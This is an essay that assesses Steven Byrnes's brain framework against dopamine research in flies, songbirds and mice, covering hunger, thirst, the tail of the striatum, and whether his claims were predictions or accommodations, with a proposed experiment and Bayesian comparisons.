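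Genes clearly specify much of this wiring. The same types of neuron recur from fly to fly, and the layout was the same in the three compartments that researchers had already mapped in a second fly, of the other sex. But besides innate signals, many dopamine neurons receive direct input from output neurons, whose activity depends on what the fly has learned. Some of this feedback stays within a compartment and some crosses to another. The fly needs it in one compartment to form a lasting memory of nutritious food, and in another to unlearn an association with something bad. Byrnes's long-term predictors have a similar loop, in which innate circuits return the predictor's own output as its target. The feedback is therefore compatible with his framework, but it means that a dopamine neuron with an innate position in the circuit can carry a largely learned signal.

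Dopamine neurons also vary within compartments. Li and colleagues sorted them into 40 possible functional groups by their inputs, and estimated that dopamine could act separately on at least 20 zones. In one compartment, some dopamine neurons connect mainly to Kenyon cells that carry visual information, and others mainly to Kenyon cells that carry smell. This division follows the learner's inputs rather than its outputs, so it looks more like the feature-specific model than like separate right answers.

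How far this evidence applies to mammals depends partly on ancestry. Byrnes cites two proposals that the mushroom body and part of the vertebrate forebrain descend from the same structure. As he describes them, Tomer and colleagues (2010) match the mushroom body with the cortex, while Strausfeld and Hirth (2013) match it with the hippocampus and amygdala. He first thought the resemblance was probably not a coincidence. He now says only that a common origin is possible, and that nervous systems have changed a great deal in the 600 million years since the last common ancestor. Neither proposal matches the mushroom body with the striatum as a whole, where he now places most Thought Assessors.

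The mushroom body's layout also closely resembles that of the cerebellum, which delivers its teaching signals through a different kind of fibre and without dopamine. Byrnes attributes this resemblance to convergent evolution. If evolution arrived at the same design twice, it could have done so a third time in the forebrain, but it need not have. The fly shows that a brain can use many innate dopamine teaching signals. This makes the idea more plausible for mammals but does not show that mammals have them.

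### A songbird's separate channel

Zebra finches are much closer relatives of mammals. A young male memorizes an adult tutor's song, then practises until his own resembles it. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) recorded from dopamine neurons in singing birds while making some syllables sound distorted to them. The neurons' activity fell after a distorted syllable. When the birds had come to expect distortion at a certain point in the song and heard none, activity rose at that point. Schultz found the same pattern in monkeys given juice, but in the finches the signal depended on whether the song sounded better or worse than expected.

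The dopamine signals for song errors go to the part of the brain that controls singing. According to *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018), fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the VTA project there, and those were the ones that carried song errors. Most of the neurons that project to other movement areas carried no information about song. Many of the other neurons instead fired when the birds heard bursts of noise.

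The same paper reports that birds change the pitch of a syllable to escape a song-like noise, yet they came to prefer a place where they heard noise. Separate rewards for singing and for choosing where to go could produce both effects. A single reward could not easily do so, because it would have to be either positive or negative for the noise. Kasdin and Duffy (2025) summarize causal evidence for the reward for singing. When researchers activated the dopamine fibres in the song area each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the bird began to sing that syllable higher. Disrupting dopamine there impaired the bird's ability to adjust its pitch.

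The source of the signal is harder to reconcile with the framework. Byrnes suspected that the tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus, judges whether the song sounds right, but the standard for that judgment is a song the bird memorized earlier. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) treats song learning as a problem in which the bird has to build its own reward function by comparing what it hears with that memory. The comparison may well involve the cortex. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (2014) describes a pathway from a cortex-like area to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Neurons in this pathway responded quickly when the researchers disrupted what a singing bird heard.

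So genes seem to determine where the song error signal goes, while the bird learns from experience what counts as an error. Byrnes could reply that the innate part is a rule that makes matching the tutor's song rewarding. The song signal would then still count as a local reward in his theory, but the idea that a teaching signal must convey an evaluation that innate circuits can compute by themselves would be weaker. If a learned area can supply the standard for song, it might do so for other skills too.

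### Food, water and what they do to the body

The source is much clearer for thirst and hunger. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, deprived mice of water overnight, let them drink for five minutes, and watched individual dopamine neurons in the VTA through a tiny lens. As expected, some neurons (22%) became active as the mice licked. About ten minutes after the first lick, well after the bottle had been removed, a second, larger wave of activity began in 39% of the neurons.

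The delay suggested that the neurons were responding to water entering the blood. Several tests supported this:

- Salty water that dehydrates the body caused the response to licking but no second wave.
- Water put directly into the stomach caused a delayed response without any drinking, and it lasted about half an hour.
- Water injected into the abdomen raised many neurons' activity, while concentrated salt lowered it, in step with changes in the concentration of the blood.

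Liquid food in the stomach activated 10% of the neurons during the infusion and 13% afterwards. How strongly a neuron responded to food did not predict how strongly it responded to water, even at the same stage of digestion, and its response during licking did not predict its response later. If the neurons had all carried the same signal at different strengths, both comparisons would have shown a clear correlation.

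Grove and colleagues then traced the hydration signal to inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, which connect to the VTA and also became active after a water infusion. When the researchers silenced these neurons before an infusion, the dopamine neurons no longer responded. Separate neurons that drive thirst set the size of the response. Activating these thirst neurons in mice that had drunk enough did little to dopamine activity by itself, but the next water infusion had a large effect, as though the mice were thirsty. An innate circuit that measures a bodily quantity, adjusts the signal for need and passes it to dopamine neurons closely fits what Byrnes means by the Steering Subsystem.

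Different target regions also received different signals. Food in the gut mainly raised dopamine in the basolateral amygdala, which earlier experiments had shown was necessary for learning about flavours. Water in the gut raised it in several regions, but not in the nucleus accumbens. After the body absorbed the water, dopamine rose in the VTA itself and in the dorsal striatum.

To test whether the late signal contributes to learning, the researchers gave mice two flavoured drinks. Every lick sent an equal volume of liquid into the stomach, water for one flavour and salt solution for the other. After three sessions with each, the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had come with water, even after the infusions stopped. In another version, the mice could drink for only ten minutes, and when the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons for the next 50 minutes, the mice did not learn the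 preference.

This is strong evidence that dopamine activity long after a drink helps mice learn which drink to choose. It is weaker evidence for a separate teaching signal for hydration, because the researchers silenced VTA dopamine neurons in general, not only the ones that track hydration. A single reward signal that rose when the body absorbed water would have produced the same learning. To show that the hydration signal trains its own part of the brain, researchers would have to silence only the hydration neurons and find that mice could still learn about food.

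Fast signals are also less cleanly separated. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) presented mice with cues for food and cues for water in the same session, and found that overlapping groups of dopamine neurons responded to both. Stimulating neurons that drive hunger increased responses to food cues and left responses to water cues unchanged. The brain must therefore distinguish food from water before the signal reaches the dopamine neurons, but it doesn't need a separate set of dopamine neurons for each cue.

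The experiments on hunger and thirst support the idea of several innate rewards more than they support the rest of the framework. Millidge and colleagues' reward-bases model would predict much the same results. A visceral Thought Assessor needs a target other than reward, such as whether to salivate, but rehydration is rewarding for a thirsty mouse.

### Three accounts of the tail of the striatum

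The tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, receives much of its input from sensory areas of the cortex. The dopamine released there is among the best evidence against a single reward signal, but researchers disagree about what the brain learns from it.

One account is that dopamine in the tail of the striatum teaches animals to avoid threats. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, found that dopamine fibres there responded more strongly to newer and more intense stimuli, but did not track the value of rewards. Mice without these dopamine neurons still backed away from a new or intense stimulus at first, but did not keep avoiding it as other mice did. The first reaction therefore does not need this dopamine, which seems instead to reinforce avoidance. Menegas and colleagues also found that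 mice steered away from a choice that triggered artificial activation of the fibres, and that this activation partly restored their avoidance of an object they had got used to.

Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019) describe the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum as a prediction error for external threats, and Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) report an aversive prediction error in the same pathway as animals learn that a cue means danger. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, mice had to pass a moving object to get a reward. Dopamine in the tail made them keep away, even when this meant missing the reward. Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied a similar conflict in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local evaluation*. They attribute overall evaluation to dopamine in the ventral striatum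 and more local evaluation to dopamine in the tail.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, propose something quite different, namely that dopamine in the tail strengthens habits. The error is

action prediction error = action taken − how strongly the situation predicted it

Suppose a mouse hears a high tone and turns left. If it has no habit yet, the prediction for turning left is 0.5 and the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After long practice the prediction might be 0.9, so the error is 0.1. The formula doesn't include reward, so learning from this error makes the mouse more likely to repeat whatever it did the last time it heard the tone.

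In their task, mice heard a mixture of tones and went to a left or right port, depending on whether most were low or high. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, but the sounds and the size of the reward had no significant effect. The response shrank as the mice learned, and changes in how they moved explained little of the decrease. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the response to the same turn grew again, as the formula predicts.

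Stimulating dopamine artificially as the mice chose a port gradually biased them towards the port on the side opposite the stimulation. It did not make them turn that way on the same trial, so it seems to have worked through learning. Stimulation after the choice had no effect, and mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received it.

The claim that the signal does not respond to reward needs some caution. Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice because dopamine in the supposed tail recordings rose at rewards, which had not been seen there in earlier studies. The fibres in those mice may well have missed the tail, since a neighbouring region does respond to reward. But excluding them also makes it less surprising that the remaining mice showed no such response.

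Byrnes's account differs from both. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* he noted that the tail receives input from the part of the cortex that recognizes objects, and suggested that dopamine in the tail rewards that part for directing attention to things that matter. That is a local reward, like the one in his example of a lion hidden in the grass, rather than a supervised error for a bodily reaction.

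| Account | What should raise dopamine | What should lower it | What artificial dopamine should teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A new, intense or dangerous stimulus | An expected threat that never comes | Avoid whatever came before |
| Habit | An action that the situation did not predict | Failure to take the predicted action | Repeat the action in the same situation |
| Attention | Noticing something important, whether dangerous or attractive | Attending to something that turns out not to matter | Attend to the same thing again |

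The lack of reward responses counts somewhat against the attention account, because Byrnes expected the tail to learn to notice exciting things as well as dangerous ones. However, a mouse licking water from a spout in front of it does not need to find anything. A fairer test would hide a small sign of food among distractions and record what happens when the animal spots it. Evidence from monkeys also gives the account some support. Greenstreet and colleagues note that dopamine neurons connected to the tail are active before a monkey moves its eyes to the opposite side. They interpret this as an action signal, but attention usually shifts along with the eyes, so the activity could also reflect attention.

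The two better-tested accounts conflict most directly over the effects of stimulation. Mice avoided it in one laboratory and were indifferent to it in the other, even at higher power than the habit experiment needed. Both accounts could still be right, because Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats in the same region of the same mice. They suggest that *Vglut2* neurons carry the threat signal and *Anxa1* neurons carry the action signal. This fits the recordings by Azcorra and colleagues, in which *Vglut2* fibres responded strongly to puffs of air and *Anxa1* fibres were most active when mice sped up. Stimulating one type at a time would show whether each drives a different kind of learning.

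The threat signal is the more promising of the two for Byrnes's framework, because innate circuits could detect novelty and loudness. But part of the signal seems to be learned. *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons for auditory threat memories* (2025) reports that input from the cortex helps activate these dopamine neurons when a sound triggers the memory of a threat. It also describes the central amygdala as the main source of control over these neurons, and Byrnes puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem.

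The action signal poses a deeper problem. It specifies what a circuit's output should have been, so it is a supervisory signal in the narrow sense. But the target is whatever the animal has just done, and the animal usually did it because another part of the striatum had learned that it leads to reward. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only action errors never learned the task, because it kept repeating its own random choices. When they added it to a learner trained by reward, the pair learned faster than the reward learner alone, and control could pass to the habit trained by action errors. If the tail of the striatum works this way, one learned circuit can supply another with its targets. Finding a dopamine signal with its own target would then not be enough to show that an innate circuit had set the target.

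### What the wiring allows

Under the framework, a dopamine neuron that trains one Thought Assessor should get its most important inputs from the matching innate circuit, perhaps along with the assessor's own prediction. Researchers can find a neuron's inputs with a modified rabies virus, which infects chosen cells and then spreads backwards across one connection.

In 2012 Watabe-Uchida and colleagues used this method to map the inputs to dopamine neurons in the VTA and SNc. They found inputs from all over the brain, including the cortex, striatum, hypothalamus and brainstem. In 2015 Menegas and colleagues compared dopamine neurons that project to different regions. Most groups had broadly similar inputs, but the inputs to neurons that project to the tail of the striatum differed. These maps pool the inputs of many dopamine neurons, so they could hide a set of neurons that each receive input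 from only one source. In 2016 Tian and colleagues recorded from the input neurons themselves and found that many already carried mixtures of information about reward and expectation, which makes that possibility less likely.

Mixed inputs fit poorly with a simple picture in which one innate circuit sends its signal through one dopamine neuron. They do not rule out separate teaching signals, because any neuron that computes an error must receive both a target and a prediction, and the prediction must come from a part of the brain that learns. A dopamine neuron in the fly typically has about 31 strongly connected input neurons, and Li and colleagues could still match the teaching signals with what each one teaches. The virus also shows only that a connection exists. Grove and colleagues had to silence the hypothalamic neurons to learn that the hydration signal depended on them.

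The outgoing fibres are a bigger obstacle. One dopamine neuron's fibres cover only 2.7% of one side of the striatum in the measurement that Millidge and colleagues cite, so different parts can receive different signals. But the central amygdala is far smaller, and Byrnes expects it to contain dozens of separately taught zones. If it had 40 equal zones, almost all of a dopamine neuron's fibres there would have to stay within a fortieth of its area. Fibres that spread as widely as they do in the striatum would cover many zones at once. Measurements from the striatum don't show how far the fibres spread in the amygdala.

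Reasonable evidence supports the existence of the zones. Byrnes cites a 1967 experiment in which stimulating different spots in the amygdalas of anaesthetized cats produced sniffing, licking, swallowing, urination or signs of aggression. He also cites Lischinsky and colleagues (2023), who studied two groups of amygdala neurons that are distinct from early in embryonic development. The groups became active in different circumstances and connected to different cells. Both findings concern the outputs, so they show that genes can tie particular neurons to particular reactions but not whether each set of neurons has its own teaching signal.

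Byrnes's main evidence that innate circuits supply the teaching signals is that dopamine rises at unpleasant events in regions where he places visceral Thought Assessors. He argues that a mouse that freezes in terror should have been preparing to freeze and to release cortisol, so the circuits for both reactions should get a positive error. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* (2022) offers a simpler explanation. Dopamine fibres in the ventral nucleus accumbens and the basolateral amygdala also respond to rewards, so they may signal that something important has happened, good or bad.

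The recordings behind this interpretation combine light from many fibres, however, so they cannot show whether each zone within a region has its own dopamine signal. If a zone for freezing lay next to a zone for salivating, and each received its own dopamine teaching signal, the combined signal would still rise at both threats and food.

### An experiment that would decide it

Salivation would make a good test, because an animal needs saliva for some things it likes and some it dislikes. Researchers would first find a patch of the central amygdala where stimulation makes an animal salivate and another where it makes the animal freeze. They would then check whether the patches lie in the same place in other animals, as they should if genes determine their positions.

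Next they would record dopamine within each patch, at a scale finer than the region as a whole, while giving the animal four kinds of surprise. The main theories make different predictions for the salivation patch:

| What the dopamine there might carry | Salt when short of it | Salt after too much of it | A sour drink the animal dislikes | A sudden loud noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in overall reward | Burst | Dip | Dip | Dip |
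| Error in the amount of salt | Burst | Burst | No change | No change |
| A response to anything striking | Burst | Burst | Burst | Burst |
| Error in salivation | Burst | Burst | Burst | No change |

The freezing patch should do the reverse of the last row and respond only to the noise. Byrnes allows that dopamine might carry the negative of the error. The bursts in that row would then be dips, but the pattern would still differ from all the others.

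The researchers would then look for the source by silencing different neurons. If innate circuits set the target, the response to an unexpected taste should persist without the taste area of the cortex, but disappear without the brainstem or hypothalamic neurons that carry taste signals to the dopamine system.

The last step would test whether dopamine acts as a reward or as a right answer. The researchers would play a neutral tone and release dopamine only in the salivation patch, at a moment when the neurons there were quiet. In his 2021 post, Byrnes predicted that reward learning and supervised learning would differ in this situation. Dopamine that acts as a reward should make a quiet circuit less active next time, because it reinforces staying quiet, whereas dopamine that acts as a right answer should make the circuit more active, because it signals that the circuit should have responded.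 On his account, the animal should start to salivate when it hears the tone, without approaching the source of the sound or freezing. If it approached instead, or if dopamine in either patch produced the same mixture of reactions, the central amygdala would not have the separate teaching signals he predicts.

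## Did the framework predict the variety, or absorb it afterwards?

The salivation experiment would test a prediction that Byrnes has already published, so the result would count clearly for or against him. But experimenters reported most of the evidence about dopamine variety before Byrnes explained it. He has not claimed to have predicted it, but he did once list it among his reasons for believing the framework. He has since withdrawn most of that argument.

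### What Byrnes wrote, and when

Byrnes treated the variety as an established fact from the start. He wrote in his 2021 post *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that a large share of dopamine neurons seemed to carry a reward prediction error while other groups did other things, and he cited evidence that some fire at unpleasant events. By then, Howe and Dombeck's recordings from running mice were five years old, and Engelhard and colleagues' recordings from the virtual maze were two. He proposed his three categories of dopamine signal as an account of what such signals might be for.

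In 2022, in the fifth post of his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes gave six reasons for believing that the brain contains a large array of long-term predictors. The last was that the array would explain some of the variety among dopamine neurons. Hundreds or thousands of predictors would each need their own signal. As a rat ran through a maze, those signals would concern its hormone levels, heart rate and expectations of drinking, freezing or having a sore leg, so the activity of its dopamine neurons should rise and fall in many different ways. Byrnes concluded that if an experimenter found that a dopamine neuron's activity correlated with some aspect of behaviour, the finding was "probably consistent with my picture too". He used the virtual maze as evidence.

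Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, disagreed in a Twitter thread. He knew the maze data well. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, a collaborator had brought him the confusing results, and he at first advised fitting them to the standard prediction-error model. He later co-wrote the paper by Lee and colleagues (2024) on the feature-specific model, which explains the varied dopamine signals in the maze with a single reward.

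In January 2023 Byrnes added a note to the passage, thanking Daw. He now thought his explanation was roughly right for dopamine neurons on the fringes of the VTA and SNc, but that the finer variety experimenters usually measure had a different explanation, closer in spirit to distributional learning. He also added a warning to the 2021 post that it contained important errors. By July 2024 he had deleted most of the passage and noted that Daw had convinced him the maze recordings did not concern visceral Thought Assessors. The current version gives five reasons for the array, and variety in general is no longer one of them, though a few sentences about unusual dopamine neurons remain. In June 2026 he added a footnote calling Lee and colleagues' paper the closest match to his view in the literature, though not a perfect one.

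These revisions make the framework's claims about dopamine much narrower. In 2022 Byrnes could count almost any dopamine recording as a sign of his many predictors. He now expects visceral signals only from neurons that project to particular targets, and he explains much of the remaining variety in nearly the same way as a theory in which a single reward trains everything. The revisions make the framework easier to test, but they also mean that most of the variety measured so far does not distinguish his view from its main rival.

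### An objection and a reply

While the 2022 passage was still online, a reader objected that it should not have reassured Byrnes at all. The reader argued that if a model fits every observation, it is no more use for predicting what dopamine neurons will do than the observations alone. The reader would have expected the model to rule out some plausible firing pattern or leave a few awkward recordings unexplained, and worried that it did neither.

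The framework is compatible with a dopamine neuron that bursts, dips or does nothing when an experimenter puffs air at an animal. Byrnes did not specify whether dopamine carries a supervisory signal, an error or the negative of either. In 2021 he also allowed for a "don't flinch" circuit beside the flinch circuit, an idea he took from Mollick and colleagues. The extra circuit would learn only while the flinch circuit was active, so an animal could learn that caged lions are safe without forgetting that lions are dangerous. The two circuits might well need opposite signals.

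Byrnes has stated one firm requirement, that supervised learning by dopamine needs at least one dopamine neuron for each separate output. A macaque has enough dopamine neurons to meet this easily, even with thousands of outputs. In 2021 he also raised a case that seemed to conflict with his own account, though it did not involve dopamine recordings. A patient who reportedly lacked an amygdala seemed to have lost negative emotions but kept positive ones, whereas Byrnes thought the amygdala could trigger both kinds of reaction.

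Byrnes replied that the passage had problems, as his January 2023 note said, and that he had learned more since. He had been arguing against the 1990s theory, which implies that one dopamine signal does one clear thing, whereas experimenters find dozens of signals that correlate with all sorts of things. He agreed that hypotheses with dozens of signals are easy to think of and common in the literature, and he said that nobody serious still believes the old theory. But he had thought it worth saying how he would explain the variety, and the passage had led to useful discussion and feedback.

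He added that he had read a great many experiments and models in this area and had many unpublished opinions. He would probably explain them if he needed them to make an important point about AI safety. Otherwise, he thought, writing them down might help people build more capable AI without making it safer.

The reply is fair about the target, and the passage did prompt Daw's correction. But Byrnes conceded the most important point. If many hypotheses imply many signals, finding many signals gives little reason to prefer his.

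He also overstated how completely the field has given up the old theory. De Jong, Fraser and Lammel write in *Mesoaccumbal Dopamine Heterogeneity* that dopamine neurons in the VTA are "often thought to uniformly encode" reward prediction errors. Gershman and colleagues call the original theory "probably too simple" but want to extend it. The Transmitter describes researchers as still deciding whether to modify the theory or abandon it. Few researchers may still defend strict uniformity, but an amended theory with one reward and varied predictions is a serious competitor, and he did not argue against it in the 2022 passage.

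### When old evidence counts

Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it, which means fitting a theory to something already known. Prediction seems more impressive, though it is not obvious why the order should matter, since the theory and the fact are the same either way.

John Worrall argues that a fact can fully support a theory even if people already knew the fact, as long as the theorist did not need it to build the theory. Such a fact is "use-novel". Mercury's orbit is a standard example of an old fact that was excellent evidence for a new theory. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory implied, by about 43 arcseconds a century. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gave this figure, and the theory contained nothing he could have adjusted to produce it.

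Earlier astronomers had explained the same discrepancy with an unseen planet, choosing its mass and distance to fit. Someone who already believed in the planet could use the discrepancy to calculate its mass, but the discrepancy was much weaker evidence that the planet existed.

The framework's explanation of dopamine variety partly resembles each of these. Byrnes argued that the brainstem can often work out after the event whether a reaction was called for, and that circuits for different reactions therefore need different right answers. That argument does not depend on dopamine recordings, so the existence of variety gives the framework some support. But we can't tell from the argument which neuron carries which signal. When Byrnes interpreted the maze recordings as signals to visceral predictors, he chose the targets to fit the data, much as the astronomers chose the planet's mass.

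The fruit fly is his best example of use-novel evidence. The evidence from flies was already in print, but he recounts in *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* that he had the idea before he heard about the mushroom body, so he could not have built it on that evidence. The fly therefore supports the general mechanism as much as a new discovery would have, although it tells us little about whether mammals use it.

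Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004) instead value prediction because it can guard against overfitting. Suppose ten measurements follow a straight line with some random scatter. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it will fit the scatter as well as the trend, so it will probably predict the next measurement worse than the line would. A theorist who has fitted all the available data may have made this mistake. If she had built the theory from half of the data and then correctly predicted the rest, we would have less reason to suspect overfitting. On this view, successful prediction matters less when we can check directly how the theorist balanced simplicity against fit.

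That balance is hard to check for Byrnes's framework because he presents it in words and diagrams, gives only a rough range for the number of targets, and has not simulated the long-term predictor. A record of successful predictions would therefore be especially useful.

The feature-specific model fits the maze data well, but this is not a successful prediction either, because Daw had already seen the data. Its advantages are that anyone can simulate its equations and that it suggests further tests of which features should reach which neurons.

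### What the variety is worth in numbers

A theory gains more from beating a serious rival than an outdated one, and Bayes's rule lets us calculate how much more. Each theory starts with some probability. After an observation, we multiply that probability by how likely the observation would be if the theory were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. In this illustration, three theories start out equally probable, and the observation is that dopamine neurons differ a great deal.

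| Theory | Probability before | Chance of variety if the theory is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many innate teachers | 33% | 0.95 | 50% |
| Feature-specific errors | 33% | 0.90 | 47% |
| Single signal | 33% | 0.05 | 3% |

The variety is 19 times as likely if there are many teachers as it is under the single-signal theory (0.95 against 0.05). It is only about 1.06 times as likely as under feature-specific errors (0.95 against 0.90), so it barely helps to choose between those two. The probability of many teachers rises from 33% to 50%, but only because the single-signal theory becomes much less probable, and the feature-specific model gains nearly as much.

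More detailed observations can distinguish between the two remaining explanations. The neurons recorded in the maze differed in their activity while the mice were running but responded much more alike to water. Suppose that pattern had a probability of 0.6 under the feature-specific model and 0.2 under the 2022 version of the framework, with its hundreds of bodily targets. The pattern would then favour the feature-specific model 3 to 1, and the framework's probability would fall from 50% to about 26%.

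Azcorra and colleagues found that the *Anxa1* fibres did not detectably respond to water, which would shift the result in the opposite direction. But this finding would also support a theory in which some dopamine neurons help to control movement directly. The calculation leaves out that theory because it compares only those in the table.

Probabilities also make the reader's objection more exact. The probabilities that a theory gives to a burst, a dip and no change must add up to 1, so a theory that makes all three equally likely gives each only a third. Suppose a rival gives a burst 0.8 and the other results 0.1 each. If the neuron bursts, the evidence favours the rival by 2.4 to 1. If it dips, the evidence favours the flexible theory by more than 3 to 1. So a flexible theory can gain support, but only when its more definite rivals turn out to be wrong.

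### The claims that could have failed

Several of Byrnes's claims were definite enough to be worth scoring.

| Claim | Year | Evidence already in print | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine can carry a separate teaching signal for each output | 2021 | Yes, in flies, though Byrnes did not know it when he had the idea | Right for flies, open for mammals |
| Movement-linked dopamine goes to areas for low-level motor control | 2021 | Yes, for the most part | Roughly right about the place, doubtful about the reason |
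| No part of the brain uses TD learning | 2021 | Mixed | Probably wrong, and abandoned |
| A bird's midbrain judges whether its song sounds right | 2021 | Some, pointing to a cortex-like area | Doubtful |
| Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rewards attention to dangerous or exciting things | 2021 | Some, against the part about exciting things | Open, with some evidence against |
| Small zones of the amygdala receive separate dopamine signals | 2021 | Nothing clear either way | Open |
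| Dopamine makes a quiet circuit more active next time in supervised areas, and less active in reward areas | 2021 | Only indirect evidence | Open |
| Variety in the virtual maze comes from visceral predictors | 2022 | The recordings, but not this explanation | Withdrawn |
| Each visceral quantity has optimistic and pessimistic predictors | 2022 | Only for reward | Open |
| Visceral signals come from dopamine neurons on the fringes of the VTA and SNc | 2023 | Some, in favour | Open |

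None of these is yet a clear case of Byrnes predicting a new fact about dopamine in mammals and an experiment later confirming it.

The claim about movement comes closest to a prediction. Byrnes proposed a local reward for quick, economical movement. He argued that this would not teach an animal to lie still, because the cortex would not propose lying still when that conflicted with the animal's current plan. Routine movements would use about as much energy as expected and so cause little error, while larger ones would cause errors that differed from muscle to muscle. This fitted a report by Schultz that varied dopamine responses accompany large movements but not small, practised ones. Byrnes then guessed that the signals go specifically to areas for low-level motor control, and said he had found no literature for or against this.

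Howe and Dombeck had already found signals tied to running in dopamine fibres of the dorsal striatum, which helps to control movement, in 2016. Azcorra and colleagues later linked such signals to a genetic subtype of dopamine neuron. If Byrnes had not seen the 2016 paper, he could not have built its result into his framework, so he deserves some credit for predicting it. But the prediction was not very risky. People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine in the dorsal striatum and have trouble moving, so most theories would have predicted movement signals there.

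The timing fits his reason less well. The fibres became active just before a mouse started running, and stimulating them could start a run. A grade for how well the mouse moved should arrive during or after the movement. The activity that followed each burst of acceleration could still be such a grade, but nobody in these experiments measured whether it tracked wasted energy.

His boldest claim, which he took from the PVLV model, was that no part of the brain uses TD learning. By 2022 he was describing his long-term predictor as a close relative of TD learning, and he now calls it a hybrid of TD learning and supervised learning. The 2025 experiments on the loop between the nucleus accumbens and its dopamine neurons suggest that the brain does make the TD comparison. The revised framework was compatible with this result before the experiments, but so was the theory from the 1990s.

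Some of the evidence that Byrnes found encouraging is harder to classify as predicted or absorbed afterwards. Verharen, Zhu and Lammel's 2020 review listed five regions where dopamine rises at unpleasant events, and Byrnes had assigned supervised learning to four of them. He had separate reasons for this, including the stimulation experiment on cats' amygdalas and evidence that stimulating part of the prefrontal cortex widens the pupils and changes the heart rate. The match could therefore count as use-novel.

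However, he needed a different explanation, based on attention, for the fifth region, the tail of the striatum. He has also changed where he places the predictors, which in 2022 were in the medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and striatum. He now places most of them in the striatum and similar structures, but still counts the medial prefrontal cortex as a match because he allows that some parts of the cortex work like Thought Assessors. The earlier version implied that teaching signals should reach that region, while the current version only allows for the possibility.

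A 2014 report by Lammel and colleagues also encouraged Byrnes. It described dopamine neurons in the inner rear part of the VTA that have little or none of an electrical current found in other dopamine neurons. These neurons project to roughly the areas where he expected supervised learning. But he had predicted that the receiving circuits would respond differently to dopamine, and a difference among the neurons that release it does not test that prediction. He still finds the report intriguing but says he has no more specific explanation for it.

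The wiring that leaves the striatum offers a little more support. Byrnes quotes a 2008 description by Heimer and colleagues of fibres from the core of the nucleus accumbens, which run in tight bundles and end in or near particular structures. Fibres from the accumbens shell and the extended amygdala spread out much more loosely and make contacts all along their route. Byrnes expects this looser pattern if hundreds of small groups of visceral neurons each have a separate destination, and the framework does place visceral predictors in the shell. But the description was already 14 years old when he began the series, and the looser pattern would also be consistent with a signal shared by many destinations.

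### The opinions Byrnes has not published

The table can cover only what Byrnes has published. His unpublished opinions might include successful forecasts, failures or a more exact theory that answers the reader's objection, but none of these can count for or against the framework while they remain unpublished. When a recording seems not to fit, outsiders cannot tell whether it contradicts his actual view or only a simplified public version of it.

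His reason for withholding them is coherent. A detailed account of how the brain learns so quickly could help someone build a more capable AI, and he does not think the world is ready to control one. But the secrecy also has a downside for safety, because people who want to rely on the framework have to judge it from its less precise parts.

He could make testable predictions without revealing the reasoning behind them. Before an experiment, he could write down the result he expected and publish a cryptographic hash of the text. The hash would not reveal the prediction, but anyone could later use it to check that he had not changed the text. He could also give the prediction to a few neuroscientists who agreed to keep it private until the results came out.

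Some predictions might not need to be secret even by his own standard. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine* he urged neuroscientists to work out how the innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem produce human drives, because he thought this would help with safety. Work on the visceral signals largely belongs to that project. If he predicted that dopamine in one patch of the amygdala should rise when an animal needs saliva, he would be saying where a teaching signal goes but very little about how the cortex learns.

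## Is the division between learning and steering sound apart from dopamine?

Even if every dopamine neuron carried the same signal, Byrnes could still be right that most of the brain starts out useless and learns under the direction of a smaller, inborn part. The inborn part would have fewer ways to guide learning. But his theory requires that the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and the rest of the Learning Subsystem start life without useful content, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain plenty of it. The evidence about the hypothalamus and brainstem is much stronger than the evidence about the cortex.

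### What "learning from scratch" allows

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes gives two examples of learning from scratch: a machine-learning model whose adjustable numbers start random, and a memory that starts empty. Either can have an elaborate design. A convolutional network, a common tool for recognizing images, looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. This design builds in strong assumptions about images, but the network still can't tell a cat from a car before training.

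By the same standard, genes can determine how many layers the cortex has, which areas connect to which, and how fast each area learns at each age, but they cannot set the connections so that certain neurons already represent a snake or the cortex makes a newborn turn towards its mother before any learning.

This does not imply that animals are blank slates, because inborn rewards, such as the reward a squirrel gets from burying nuts, can still steer the cortex's learning in the same direction in every member of a species.

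Brains grow gradually, so there is no obvious moment when the connections are random and learning is about to begin. Byrnes has suggested avoiding this problem by asking whether a future program that does the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, could be a learning-from-scratch algorithm. This makes the claim clearer, but nobody can run the test yet.

### Why Byrnes thinks the cortex starts out empty

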